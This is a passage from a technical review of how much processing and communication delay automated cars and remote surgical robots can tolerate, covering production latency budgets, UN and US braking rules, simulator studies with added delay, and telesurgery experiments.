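A more recent production design allows considerably more time than the figures from 2018 and 2020. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer for automated driving, developed at Sony Honda Mobility and Honda, with a time budget of about 350 ms. The budget covers the time from the middle of the front camera's exposure, the moment the image represents, to when the planner delivers a path for the car to follow.

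Between those two moments, neural networks extract features from each camera's image. Another network combines these features with laser-scanner and radar data into a view of the scene from above. Other programs track objects and lanes and add information such as road signs. A neural planner then chooses the path. Each program must finish within a 100 ms cycle. Because several programs run one after another, each path takes about 300 ms to produce, but the car can still get a new path every 100 ms.

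The engineers saved time mostly by reducing waiting. In an earlier version, the merging program ran on a fixed 100 ms timer and waited for every source of data, so one late source could delay all later steps by a full cycle. In the new version, each piece of data carries the time when its source image was exposed, and the merging program starts as soon as the matching pieces arrive. The engineers also moved the whole chain from perception to planning onto one chip, because messages between chips took an unpredictable amount of time.

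The chain then took 296 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 15 ms. The budget is more than three standard deviations above the average, so overruns would be rare if the timings followed a bell curve. But Saito and colleagues measured the timings in stationary and predefined scenarios, and they expect more variation when there are more objects and lanes to process. They have not established an upper bound on how long the chain can take.

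The budget excludes capturing the sensor data and moving the car, which have separate budgets for which Saito and colleagues give no figures. If the network and the mechanical parts needed the same 20 ms as in the shuttle, the car would start to react about 316 ms after the exposure. Building up full braking force would take longer. The paper also does not explain how the companies arrived at 350 ms, except that it is a production target for the conditions in which the car will drive.

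These limits are hard to compare directly, because each clock starts and stops at a different point:

| | Clock starts | Clock stops | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2018 | sensor data captured | driving decision made | 100 ms for 99.99% of responses | met only with accelerator chips |
| Yu and colleagues, 2020 | event sensed | vehicle starts to react | about 190 ms for an obstacle 5 m ahead | 184 ms on average |
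| Saito and colleagues, 2026 | middle of camera exposure | planner delivers a path | about 350 ms | 296 ms on average |

One design does not represent a whole industry, but this one shows that a carmaker in 2026 can plan a production car around more than three times the well-known figure. At 100 km/h, the car travels 9.7 metres in 350 ms, so the choice makes sense only if its sensors recognise obstacles from far enough away.

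### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

None of these figures has legal force. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) comes closest to setting a reaction time in law. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". As guidance on what is preventable, the regulation provides two mathematical models of a competent and careful human driver. The system should avoid any crash that the modelled driver could have avoided.

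The first model represents a driver who responds only by braking. When a car in the next lane starts to move over, the driver notices once its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the brakes take a further 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). Braking therefore starts 1.15 seconds after the driver notices the other car and reaches full strength after 1.75 seconds. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels 19 metres before it begins to slow down.

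The second model driver anticipates collisions by continually checking whether the two cars' paths are likely to cross, and brakes in proportion to the danger. The reaction time is 0.75 seconds. Braking is gentle at first, up to 4 m/s², and rises to at most 6 m/s² if a collision is close.

An automated system usually has plenty of time by these standards. The Honda design's 296 ms is about a quarter of the 1.15 seconds that the driver in the first model needs to start braking. But on the full-size Autoware car that He and Shi timed, the slowest response took 1,418 ms from perception to decision, which is longer than the model driver needs.

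The numbers in the first model came largely from Japan. The original version of the rules, *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), attributes the 0.4 seconds to Japanese research with a driving simulator and the 0.75 seconds to "common data in Japan". The time for the brakes to build up came from experiments in Japan and others by the US road-safety regulator. The 2023 version keeps the numbers but drops the notes that gave their sources.

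### A hidden limit of a third of a second

The regulation's main text contains a stricter requirement for cars that cut in. Time to collision is the gap to the other car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The system must avoid the collision whenever, at a defined moment in the manoeuvre,

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed between the two cars. The first term is the part of the gap that a car braking at 6 m/s² needs to match the slower car's speed, expressed in seconds. The 0.35 seconds must cover everything else. If the automated car is 40 km/h faster, the formula gives 1.28 seconds, or a gap of 14.2 metres.

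Brakes use up much of that allowance. If deceleration builds up at the rate in the regulation's driver models, reaching 6 m/s² takes 0.47 seconds and adds as much stopping distance as 0.24 seconds of latency. That leaves about 0.11 seconds for the sensors and the computer, very close to the 2018 figure. A car with stronger brakes would have a little more time.

The 0.11 seconds start when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, but the requirement applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. A system that starts working at the first visible movement therefore has about 0.83 seconds. If its chain takes 0.3 seconds, it can track the other car for about half a second before it must treat the movement as a lane change. A system that does nothing until the wheel reaches the 0.3-metre point has only the 0.11 seconds, which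 is too short for the shuttle's computer or the Honda design.

The rule for following another car allows more time. At 60 km/h, the United Nations text requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, and the system must not hit the car ahead even if that car brakes as hard as it can. If both cars brake equally well, the follower can start braking up to 1.6 seconds after the leader. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s² and the follower at only 6 m/s², the follower must start within about 1.1 seconds.

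### The model drivers in real near-crashes

A benchmark driver is useful only if careful people drive that way. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from American roads in which a slower car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. The recordings came from a study that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers.

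The researchers reconstructed each event on a computer and removed the human driver's braking, so that the car continued at a constant speed. With no driver reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The researchers then put each model driver in control.

The first model reacted in 34 of the events. In 27 of those it braked later than the real driver had, and the median difference across the 34 was half a second. It crashed three times. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five cases it was more than two seconds early, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away.

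Olleja and colleagues attribute the first model's lateness to its fixed times. The model driver waits for the other car to drift 0.375 metres and then takes 1.15 seconds to respond, whether that car is easing over or swerving. Real drivers respond sooner when a situation is urgent, and in all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly.

If the benchmark is too slow, a system could pass even though it crashes where an ordinary driver would not. If the benchmark is too cautious, the law may require a system to avoid crashes that no careful human could have avoided. Such a benchmark might also favor cars that brake whenever a vehicle in the next lane drifts slightly, which endangers whoever is behind.

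The sample is small and covers only one kind of manoeuvre. Every human driver in it avoided a crash, partly because the researchers chose near-crashes, but that choice can't explain much because only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. They also left out drivers recorded as distracted. On the other hand, two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was about average or a little worse. A model of a careful driver is hard to defend if it brakes half a second later than this group.

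### Crash tests without a stopwatch

The United States takes a different approach in FMVSS 127, its standard for automatic emergency braking in ordinary new cars, where the system brakes if the driver fails to. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2024), requires the brakes to work automatically at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the dummy vehicle or pedestrian.

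The standard sets no time for applying the brakes. NHTSA removed the word "imminent" from the test for vehicles ahead to make clear that the timing of braking is not part of the test. The standard limits latency only indirectly, and the limit depends on the rest of the car, so a carmaker can pass with a slow computer and good sensors. From 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 35 metres to stop. If it recognises a stationary obstacle at 50 metres, it has 0.66 seconds to respond. At 70 metres, it has 1.6 seconds.

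In one of the tests, both cars travel at 80 km/h, as little as 12 metres apart, and the one in front brakes. If they brake equally hard, the car behind must start braking within 0.54 seconds of the one in front to avoid a collision. It has more time if it can brake harder than the car in front.

Carmakers objected that no car could be expected to pass every time. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said that in tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres in that time. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in a set share of runs, such as five out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests, so a car with a good average response time can still fail because of an occasional slow response.

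NHTSA argued at the time that the industry could comply by September 2029. One car that cost less than the average new car had already met the performance requirements, although the Alliance said it did not avoid contact on every run of the hardest test. When an insurers' institute tested cars at 70 km/h, 10% of the 2023 models avoided a stationary vehicle in every run, compared with 56% of the 2024 models.

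On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to postpone the deadline to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the technology has not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for evidence on unnecessary braking and its dangers.

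Safety groups objected the same day. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations, called the delay unnecessary in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Chase argued that the industry already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. Chase also found it confounding that the same government department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

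A system can count towards the 90% figure and still fail the standard at high speed or at night. NHTSA's test results don't show why a car failed. A car that hits a dummy in the dark may have recognised it late, calculated slowly or braked weakly. Each fault needs a different remedy, and a faster chip would help only with slow calculation.

### Outcomes or milliseconds

Testing outcomes has a major advantage over setting a limit in milliseconds, because carmakers can use whatever design best prevents crashes. Suppose a carmaker can choose between two neural networks, one of which takes 200 ms longer but recognises obstacles ten metres further away. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres in those 200 ms, so the slower network still leaves it 7.2 metres more to stop. The slower network is better for stopping at any speed below 180 km/h, but a 100 ms limit could force the carmaker to install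 the faster one.

How strict a limit in milliseconds is depends on when the clock starts and stops. A manufacturer can meet the limit by starting the clock after the camera has processed the image, or by stopping it before the brakes respond. Meeting the limit also doesn't guarantee that the computer's answer is correct.

Outcome tests often miss rare delays. If one response in a hundred is late enough to cause a collision, and each test run depends on one response, a car still has an 82% chance of passing 20 runs. If one in 10,000 is late, the chance is 99.8%. A car's computer that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so engineers would quickly find both problems in a log of its timing. Test tracks are also simpler than city junctions, where a computer may have more to process.

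A third approach is to require a safety case from the manufacturer, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will drive. The UN's rules for driverless systems, adopted in June 2026, rely mainly on this approach. Regulation 157 already contains a version of it. The manufacturer must document its analysis of possible hazards, and the authority checks selected parts and runs its own tests. Under such rules, the manufacturer can choose the system's response time but must justify the choice.

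How well this works depends on what evidence the authority requests. It would need the slowest response times, measured in heavy traffic from camera exposure to brake movement, along with the speed and detection distance for which the manufacturer considers them fast enough. An average latency would be of little use.

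## Simulated driving with added delay

Researchers add delay to a complete driving system in a simulator to find out how much it can tolerate. This tests more than the stopping equation, which covers a single obstacle, or the phase margin, which covers an idealised steering loop.

Researchers have to add the delay because simulators usually hide it. Many use CARLA, an open-source simulator of road traffic. In its synchronous mode, the simulated world pauses until the driving software signals it to advance. The *Foundations* page of CARLA's manual recommends this mode for running driving software. In this mode, a program that takes ten seconds to compute each command drives exactly as well as one that computes the same command in ten milliseconds. The system in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) typically needs 58 ms for each step, while the simulated world advances 50 ms at a time. On a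 road it would fall behind, but in the simulator the car still gets a new command at every step.

To restore the delay, experimenters let the simulated world advance for as long as the computer would have needed, while the car holds its last steering, throttle and brake command. The new command then takes effect, based on an image that is out of date by the length of the delay. This method makes delays exact and repeatable, and it can imitate a computer that nobody has built yet. The world has to advance in short steps because, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the simulated physics becomes unreliable if a step exceeds 0.1 seconds. A one-second delay therefore needs at least ten steps.

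### Failure between 100 and 200 milliseconds

Weng and Yun tested neural networks that turn the image from one front camera directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulated car drove four routes in two towns, only one of which was used in the original training. It drove each route on empty roads, in light traffic and in heavier traffic with 20 vehicles and about 27 pedestrians. That gave 12 runs for each combination of network, image resolution and delay.

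With up to 100 ms of added delay, the car completed at least 11 of the 12 runs and collided in at most three. With 200 ms, it completed at most one run and collided in at least ten. Weng and Yun found that performance dropped sharply at about 150 ms. At that delay, one version completed 11 routes, but it collided on seven of them and crossed lane markings 66 times per route on average, compared with about ten times at 100 ms.

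Twelve runs are enough to establish the failure at 200 ms. They are much weaker evidence of safety at shorter delays, because a car that collides in one run out of five still has a 7% chance of completing 12 runs without a collision.

For delays of 100 ms or more, Weng and Yun also lengthened the time between commands to match the delay. With 200 ms of delay, the car got a new command five times a second, compared with 20 times a second without added delay. Each command was 200 ms out of date when it took effect and 400 ms out of date when the next one replaced it. If the delayed commands had still arrived every 50 ms, none would have been more than 250 ms out of date.

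The results therefore can't show how much of the harm came from late commands and how much from infrequent ones. The test is realistic for a computer that finishes one image before it starts the next, because slower processing makes its commands both later and less frequent. A pipelined computer like Honda's gives late but frequent commands, so Weng and Yun's limit doesn't carry over to it directly.

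### Fewer decisions per second

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, found a much gentler decline. They tested UniAD, a large driving network with separate modules for tasks such as tracking objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. UniAD drove 220 routes of about 150 metres each, with situations such as cars cutting in or obstacles in the lane. The driving score is the percentage of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, so a perfect driver scores 100.

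UniAD scored 32.85 at one decision a second and 39.53 at 20 decisions a second, an improvement of 20%. At higher rates, the score levelled off at about 40. The ride became less smooth as the rate rose, probably because the planner changed its plan more often.

The rise from 1 to 20 decisions a second is probably real, though individual scores fluctuate. UniAD, for example, did worse at five than at three. The levelling-off is less certain. Ji and colleagues' formula rounds each delay down to whole simulator steps, which usually last 50 ms. With steps of that length, every rate above ten decisions a second counts as no delay, so unless they shortened the steps, the levelling-off may be an artefact of the test.

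In a second experiment, UniAD ran at its natural, uneven speed. It averaged 2.3 decisions a second but scored only 30.69, less than it had at a steady one per second. Ji and colleagues traced the problem to a routine that adjusts the planned path to avoid collisions. The routine runs only when UniAD detects a possible collision, and it takes more than 150 ms each time. The computer was therefore slowest when something was in the way, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' shuttle timings. Removing the module that triggers this collision-avoidance routine raised the score by 17%.

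### Lane keeping over a network

In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) varied only the delay, not the rate of commands. Their simulated car sent video over Wi-Fi to a second computer, which found the lane markings and sent back steering commands. The car drove at 30 km/h with no other traffic. The researchers added a constant delay to the video, the commands or both, and did 30 runs under each condition, 180 in all.

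The connection itself already delayed the video by about 62 ms and the commands by 8 to 10 ms. Adding these to the deliberate delays gives the following totals:

| Added to video | Added to commands | Total delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | about 70 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | none | about 145 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | none | about 220 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | none | about 295 ms | 37% |
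| 150 ms | 75 ms | about 295 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | about 395 ms | 10% |

As control theory predicts for late corrections, the car overshot in bends and swung from side to side until it left the lane or crashed. Khalil and Kwon emphasise that delaying the commands makes driving worse even if the video delay stays the same. This may simply be because the total delay increases, since where the delay occurs seems to matter little for a steering loop. Two conditions had the same total delay of about 295 ms, split differently between video and commands, and the car completed 11 runs in one and 9 in the other.

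Comparing only the runs that finished can be misleading. With 150 ms added to the video and 75 ms to the commands, the cars that finished strayed less from their path than those with 225 ms added to the video alone. Khalil and Kwon attribute this to survivorship, because the least stable runs had ended early and no longer counted. Even without added delay, the car was more than two metres off its path about 5% of the time, so a better controller might well tolerate more delay.

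### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies label delay. When Weng and Yun add 150 ms, each command is between 150 and 300 ms old while the car follows it, or 225 ms on average. Khalil and Kwon's car failed in half of its runs at a total delay of about 220 ms, which they also label 150 ms. The sharp drops in performance occur at similar delays in both studies when delay is measured as the age of the information the car acts on.

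UniAD's result is harder to reconcile with either. It lost only a sixth of its score when it held each command for a full second. *SWIFT* (2026), a driving system tested on the same kind of routes, fell to a score of 11 when its commands took effect a second late. Ji and colleagues' rule makes the planner skip updates, but they do not make clear whether each new command also starts late. If it takes effect immediately, their test measures the effect of infrequent decisions more than that of late ones.

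The scores also understate the effect of delay. UniAD scored only about 40 at its best, so most of what went wrong had causes other than delay. Because the scoring gives partial credit, the score falls gradually where a count of completed routes would drop sharply. The short routes also hide some of the effect, since 150 metres take only 18 seconds at 30 km/h, which leaves little time for a swing to build up.

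Delay matters more at higher speeds because the car travels further on each outdated command. Ji and colleagues tested two other planners with their real computing times included. VAD made almost ten decisions a second, yet it scored 25% lower than in the standard test, which ignores delay. TCP, a lighter network, made 20 decisions a second, and its score barely fell. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to TCP's light design and VAD's aggressive driving. But TCP also drove at only 60% of the speed of nearby traffic, while VAD drove at 166%, so TCP's slower driving may have helped it as much as its faster computing did.

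The form of a system's output also affects how well it can tolerate delay. Weng and Yun's network produces one command at a time, so if the next is late, the car has no further instructions to follow. UniAD and SWIFT plan a path (four seconds long in SWIFT's case), which a small, fast controller could keep following while the planner works. The usual way of adding delay removes this advantage because it freezes the steering and pedals regardless of what the planner has produced. This probably makes path planners look more sensitive to delay than they would be in a well-designed car.

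The choice of situation can change the result just as much. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a remote operator who tells a car whether to go ahead with a manoeuvre while another vehicle approaches. The car follows its original plan until the answer arrives. With a delay of 200 ms, it collided in 46% of left turns, 81% of right turns and every merge into a lane with oncoming traffic. Xie and colleagues designed these situations to produce conflicts, and they report no collision rates without delay, so it is unclear how many of the crashes the delay caused. Collisions in the merge fell to 16% when the operator's display took account of where the other vehicle might be by the time the answer arrived, which shows that the delay can be offset.

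Experimenters also have to know how much delay to add. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a real test vehicle ran a planning network that met a 1.2-second deadline when only its computing time was counted. With the time to prepare its input and publish its output included, the median was 1.5 seconds and every plan was late. A simulation that added only the network's computing time would have tested too short a delay. Steering adds further lag in a real car. The Toyota in *DrivingBench* typically took 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change while rolling, but 4 seconds from a standstill, because its power steering turned the wheels only once the car moved. A slow model that drives in short hops, stopping the car while it computes, therefore also steers badly.

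### Accurate or fast

A faster network reduces delay but usually detects fewer objects, so the fastest one may not be the best choice. A common way to speed up a network is to shrink its input images, and small or distant objects are the first it misses.

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, measured a detector's accuracy and delay with one number. Their test plays a video at 30 images a second and, whenever a new image arrives, compares the detector's latest finished answer with where the objects are now. An ordinary test waits for the answer and compares it with the objects in the image the detector was given. In the streaming test, a correct answer about where a car was half a second ago counts as wrong if the car has moved on.

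The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately a detector finds and outlines objects. One very accurate detector, which took 700 ms per image, scored 38.0 in the ordinary test but only 6.2 in the streaming test. A fast detector that took 31 ms scored 6.0 in the streaming test. It processed images shrunk to a fifth of their width and height, and found almost none of the small objects. In traffic, those are often the distant ones, which a fast car needs to detect early. The best detector in the streaming test took 57 ms and scored 12.0.

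Li and colleagues then improved the result without a faster chip, partly by having the processor wait for newer images. Suppose a new image arrives every 33 ms and the detector takes 50 ms to process each one. When it finishes the first image, the newest one available is 17 ms old. If the detector starts on that image at once, its output will be 67 ms out of date when it is ready. If it waits 17 ms for the next image, the output will be only 50 ms out of date. Waiting at the right moments raised the score to 13.0.

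Predicting where each object would move next raised the score further, to 16.7. Because prediction made up for some of the delay, the best detector was now a slower, more accurate one that took 93 ms and scored 17.8.

With an unlimited number of simulated graphics processors, the score rose only to 20.3, little more than half of the 38.0 from the ordinary test, because extra processors raise throughput but don't finish any single image sooner. Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that the problem is fundamental regardless of hardware. They simulated more copies of a 2017 processor, and a chip that finished each image in a tenth of the time would narrow the gap.

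*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to objects' positions in three dimensions. Its detector also predicts each object's path, so the system can update the positions while the next image is being processed. On a small onboard computer, the system kept about 80% of its ordinary accuracy.

Streaming tests measure perception but don't use the results to drive a car. Weng and Yun tested the trade-off between resolution and delay in a moving car. At three-quarters of full resolution, their network still kept the car in its lane but missed traffic lights, which are only a few pixels wide from a distance. They therefore ran it at the lower resolution, with a 50 ms delay, and switched to full resolution, with a 100 ms delay, within five metres of a traffic light.

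Over 12 runs, the switching car ran 15 red lights, compared with 42 for a car that stayed at low resolution and 14 for one that always used full resolution. Switching therefore had no advantage over constant full resolution at red lights, but it improved the rest of the driving, most clearly when Weng and Yun raised the two delays to 100 and 150 ms. At those delays, the full-resolution car collided in seven runs, while the switching car had no collisions and ran about as many red lights (17 against 18).

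The switch depended on knowing exactly where the traffic lights were. A real car could get that from a map, as Weng and Yun point out, but it would also need to switch earlier. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² with a latency of 0.1 seconds, and first recognises a red light five metres ahead, can stop in time only if it is driving at about 28 km/h or less. The two delays are also assumptions. An image with three-quarters of the width and height still has 56% of the pixels, so the real saving in computing time may be a little smaller than the half assumed in the first comparison.

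Ji and colleagues raised UniAD's rate from 22 to 31 decisions a second by storing all of its numbers in a shorter, less precise format, but the driving score fell by 24%, a loss that outweighed the gain in speed. When they shortened only the numbers in the part that extracts features from the images, the rate still rose to 28 and the score fell by 6%.

### When the car behind cannot stop

A system that misses its deadline is supposed to fall back on something safe. For many remotely driven cars, that means braking to a standstill when the connection fails. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to the car behind. Its driver cannot anticipate the stop because there is no visible red light or pedestrian to explain it.

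The starting positions came from drone recordings of a straight city street. A filter picked out every video frame in which one vehicle was following another, meaning that both pointed the same way, they were nearly in line, and no pedestrian or cyclist was beside or between them. This gave about 186,000 starting scenes. In each, the simulation made the leading vehicle lose its connection and brake at 3.4 m/s², or at half that rate in a gentler version. The follower braked at up to 3.4 m/s² after a fixed reaction time. Brettin and colleagues used two models of the following driver, so the results below are given as ranges.

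| Follower's reaction time | Collisions, normal braking | Collisions, gentler braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The highest figure, 86%, assumes a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, a value American road designers use to allow for slow drivers. The 86% figure also comes from a driver model that brakes softly at first and that researchers normally use to study traffic flow. The simpler model, which brakes at a constant rate as soon as the driver reacts, gives 65%.

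The simpler model's results mostly reflect how closely people follow each other. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second hits the first only if the time gap between them is shorter than the second driver's reaction time. The results therefore imply that about 8% of the vehicles in these scenes followed the car ahead by less than a second, and about half by less than two seconds. An automated follower that braked just as hard but reacted within half a second would have collided in less than 1% of the scenes, so the main delay here is the human follower's reaction time.

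Brettin and colleagues stress that their percentages are not crash frequencies. The simulation does not include how often connections fail or how often a remotely driven car has someone close behind it. Each video frame counts as a separate scene, so one pair of vehicles can supply many scenes, and all of them come from one stretch of road. Any overlap between two vehicles counts as a collision, so a light bump counts the same as a serious crash. The following cars have no automatic emergency braking, and none of the drivers steer.

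The simulation shows that stopping has a drawback that depends on other people. This fits the incident reports Brettin and colleagues cite of automated vehicles obstructing traffic when they stopped. Gentler braking reduces that drawback, but the car then travels farther without a connection and with nobody watching the road ahead, a risk the simulation leaves out. From 50 km/h, a car braking at 3.4 m/s² stops in 28 metres, and at half that rate it needs 57 metres.

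## Experiments on surgeons working with delay

A surgeon who operates through a robot from another city sees the result of each hand movement only after the round-trip delay, which is the teleoperation latency defined earlier. Suppose the instrument copies the hand at full scale, the hand moves at 50 mm/s and the round trip takes 300 ms. If the surgeon stops moving when the instrument's tip appears to touch the target, the tip ends up 15 mm past it.

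Operators adapt to delay by making a small movement, stopping until the picture catches up, and then correcting. *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (Lim, Richter and colleagues, 2025) traces this "move and wait" habit to W. R. Ferrell's 1965 work on remote manipulation. Moving this way protects accuracy but takes time. If reaching a target takes four corrections, waiting for the picture each time adds 0.4 seconds at a delay of 100 ms and 6 seconds at 1.5 seconds.

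Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014), in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, had people guide a robot arm along a set path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds, people began to pause between movements, which kept the arm near the path but took longer. The researchers then imposed a pace and a time limit of 90 seconds. Without the chance to pause, people strayed further from the path as the delay grew, and some could not finish. Delay can therefore slow the work when operators have time to pause, and cause errors when they don't, such as when a patient is bleeding.

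### Simulators and moving targets

Xu, Perez and colleagues (2014), in *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance*, tested 16 medical students on a surgical simulator. The students cut tissue and drove needles with delays from 0 to 1,000 ms, in steps of 100 ms. The delays came in random order, and the students didn't know which one they had. Completion time, instrument movement and errors all rose gradually with delay, and an exponential curve closely fitted the average times and movements.

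The curve steepens without a sharp bend that would mark a limit, so the limits came from the students' opinions. All of them judged delays of up to 300 ms safe, two thirds to three quarters accepted 400 to 500 ms, and fewer than a fifth accepted 800 ms or more. Xu and colleagues concluded that up to 200 ms is ideal, 300 ms is suitable, and 400 to 500 ms may be acceptable but is tiring. Medical students are not the best judges of what is safe for a patient, but the random order and blinding make the performance curve some of the better evidence in this field.

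In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), the Japanese team of Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues argued that tests like this were too easy because the targets stayed still. They put their targets on a platform that swayed by a centimetre 12 times a minute, roughly like breathing. The 34 participants were students and junior doctors, young surgeons with experience of keyhole surgery, and five senior surgeons who had used robots. They put forceps into numbered holes, picked up a rope at marked points, and moved sticks and rings, with delays of 0, 70, 100, 150, 200 and 300 ms.

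Nankaku and colleagues put the acceptable limit at 100 ms, mainly because task times differed significantly between 100 and 150 ms but not between 70 and 100 ms. A steady slowdown could produce the same pattern, though, because the first gap is 50 ms and the second only 30 ms. The increases in task time also show no clear threshold at 100 ms. Compared with no delay, the four tasks took 13 to 24% longer at 70 ms, 20 to 27% longer at 100 ms and 36 to 56% longer at 150 ms.

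Some of the slowdown at 70 ms may not come from delay, because every delayed run used compressed video, while for the runs without delay the researchers connected the endoscope straight to the screen. Participants also always faced the delays in rising order and knew which delay they were getting, so practice could have hidden part of the harm at the longer delays.

The paper's data don't support its further conclusion that experienced surgeons with 100 ms of delay could outperform less experienced ones with none. The five senior surgeons with 100 ms of delay were slower in all four tasks than the young surgeons without delay, although the difference was significant only for the rope task. They were about level with the students and junior doctors.

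Much shorter delays seem to do little harm. Takahashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraisal of telesurgery in the era of high‐speed, high‐bandwidth, secure communications*, asked 11 surgeons to remove a model gallbladder and stitch a model intestine, once with the robot in the same room and once 150 km away. The remote link added 29 ms of delay. Removing the gallbladder took 8% longer on average and stitching took 2% longer, but neither difference was significant, and accuracy and errors hardly changed.

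### Operations with added delay

Peg and ring exercises leave out most of what makes surgery difficult. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery*, used live pigs, with the surgeons in Beijing and the robot 3,000 km away in Sanya. The total delay was about 170 ms, including 50 ms for the network round trip. In one part of the study, the researchers raised the total to 270 and then 320 ms while six experienced surgeons performed tasks that included removing part of a kidney.

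The surgeons finished every task. They rated their workload on six scales from 0 to 20, and no rating changed significantly at 270 ms. At 320 ms, their average score for time pressure rose from 1.8 to 3.2 and for effort from 1.3 to 3.3. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that safety was falling and called 320 ms, the longest delay they tested, the upper acceptable limit. Surgeons might have coped with longer delays, and workload ratings from six people can't establish that 320 ms is safe.

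The study included 108 operations, but 93 of them ran with the connection's natural delay. Its most realistic emergencies, a torn kidney vein and a bleeding artery in the pelvis, also provide little evidence about delay, because Wang and colleagues report those tests by bandwidth (how much data the connection can carry).

When bandwidth drops, their system sends a less detailed picture, which keeps the delay from growing. At 1 to 5 megabits a second, down from the usual 15 to 20, the surgeons could still work, but their score for time pressure rose to 4.7. This increase was larger than the one caused by 320 ms of delay, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that latency matters more than bandwidth. At 0.7 megabits a second, the surgeons had trouble telling tissues apart, and the researchers could not test the operations.

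*Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care* (Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest delays in this group of experiments. Surgeons at two American universities 681 miles (1,096 km) apart operated on cadavers at each other's sites. They removed 12 gallbladders and did the dissection for 14 partial removals of the colon. The robot had a delay of 50 ms, and the fibre-optic network added 28 ms. The researchers added up to 300 ms more to imitate a satellite link, for a maximum total of 378 ms.

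Neither the surgeons' workload nor a senior surgeon's ratings of their performance got worse with delay. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that surgeons tolerate much more latency than earlier work reported. In an article by the University of Illinois Chicago, Bartlett dismisses the often-repeated limit of 150 ms as conjecture and adds, "Nobody had done any real experiments to say what latency is tolerable."

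That is an overstatement, because Xu, Nankaku and Wang had each done such experiments with their colleagues. Nankaku and colleagues also list older laboratory studies in which delays of 250, 300 and even 500 ms were judged acceptable.

One of the cadaver results also suggests a problem with the study's design. The colon operations got faster as the delay increased. Delay can't plausibly speed up surgery, so something else must have changed too, most likely how much practice the surgeons had. If they worked with the longer delays later, their improvement could have cancelled out the harm from delay, and the study can't separate the two effects.

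The sample is also small. If a delay caused an injury in one operation out of 20, there would still be a 26% chance of seeing none in 26 operations. There was one injury, to a bile duct. Bartlett and colleagues say the cadaver was poorly preserved and the surgeon made no error in dissection. They may be right, but one case isn't enough to tell. Cadavers also don't breathe or bleed, and the researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out the time needed to stop bleeding.

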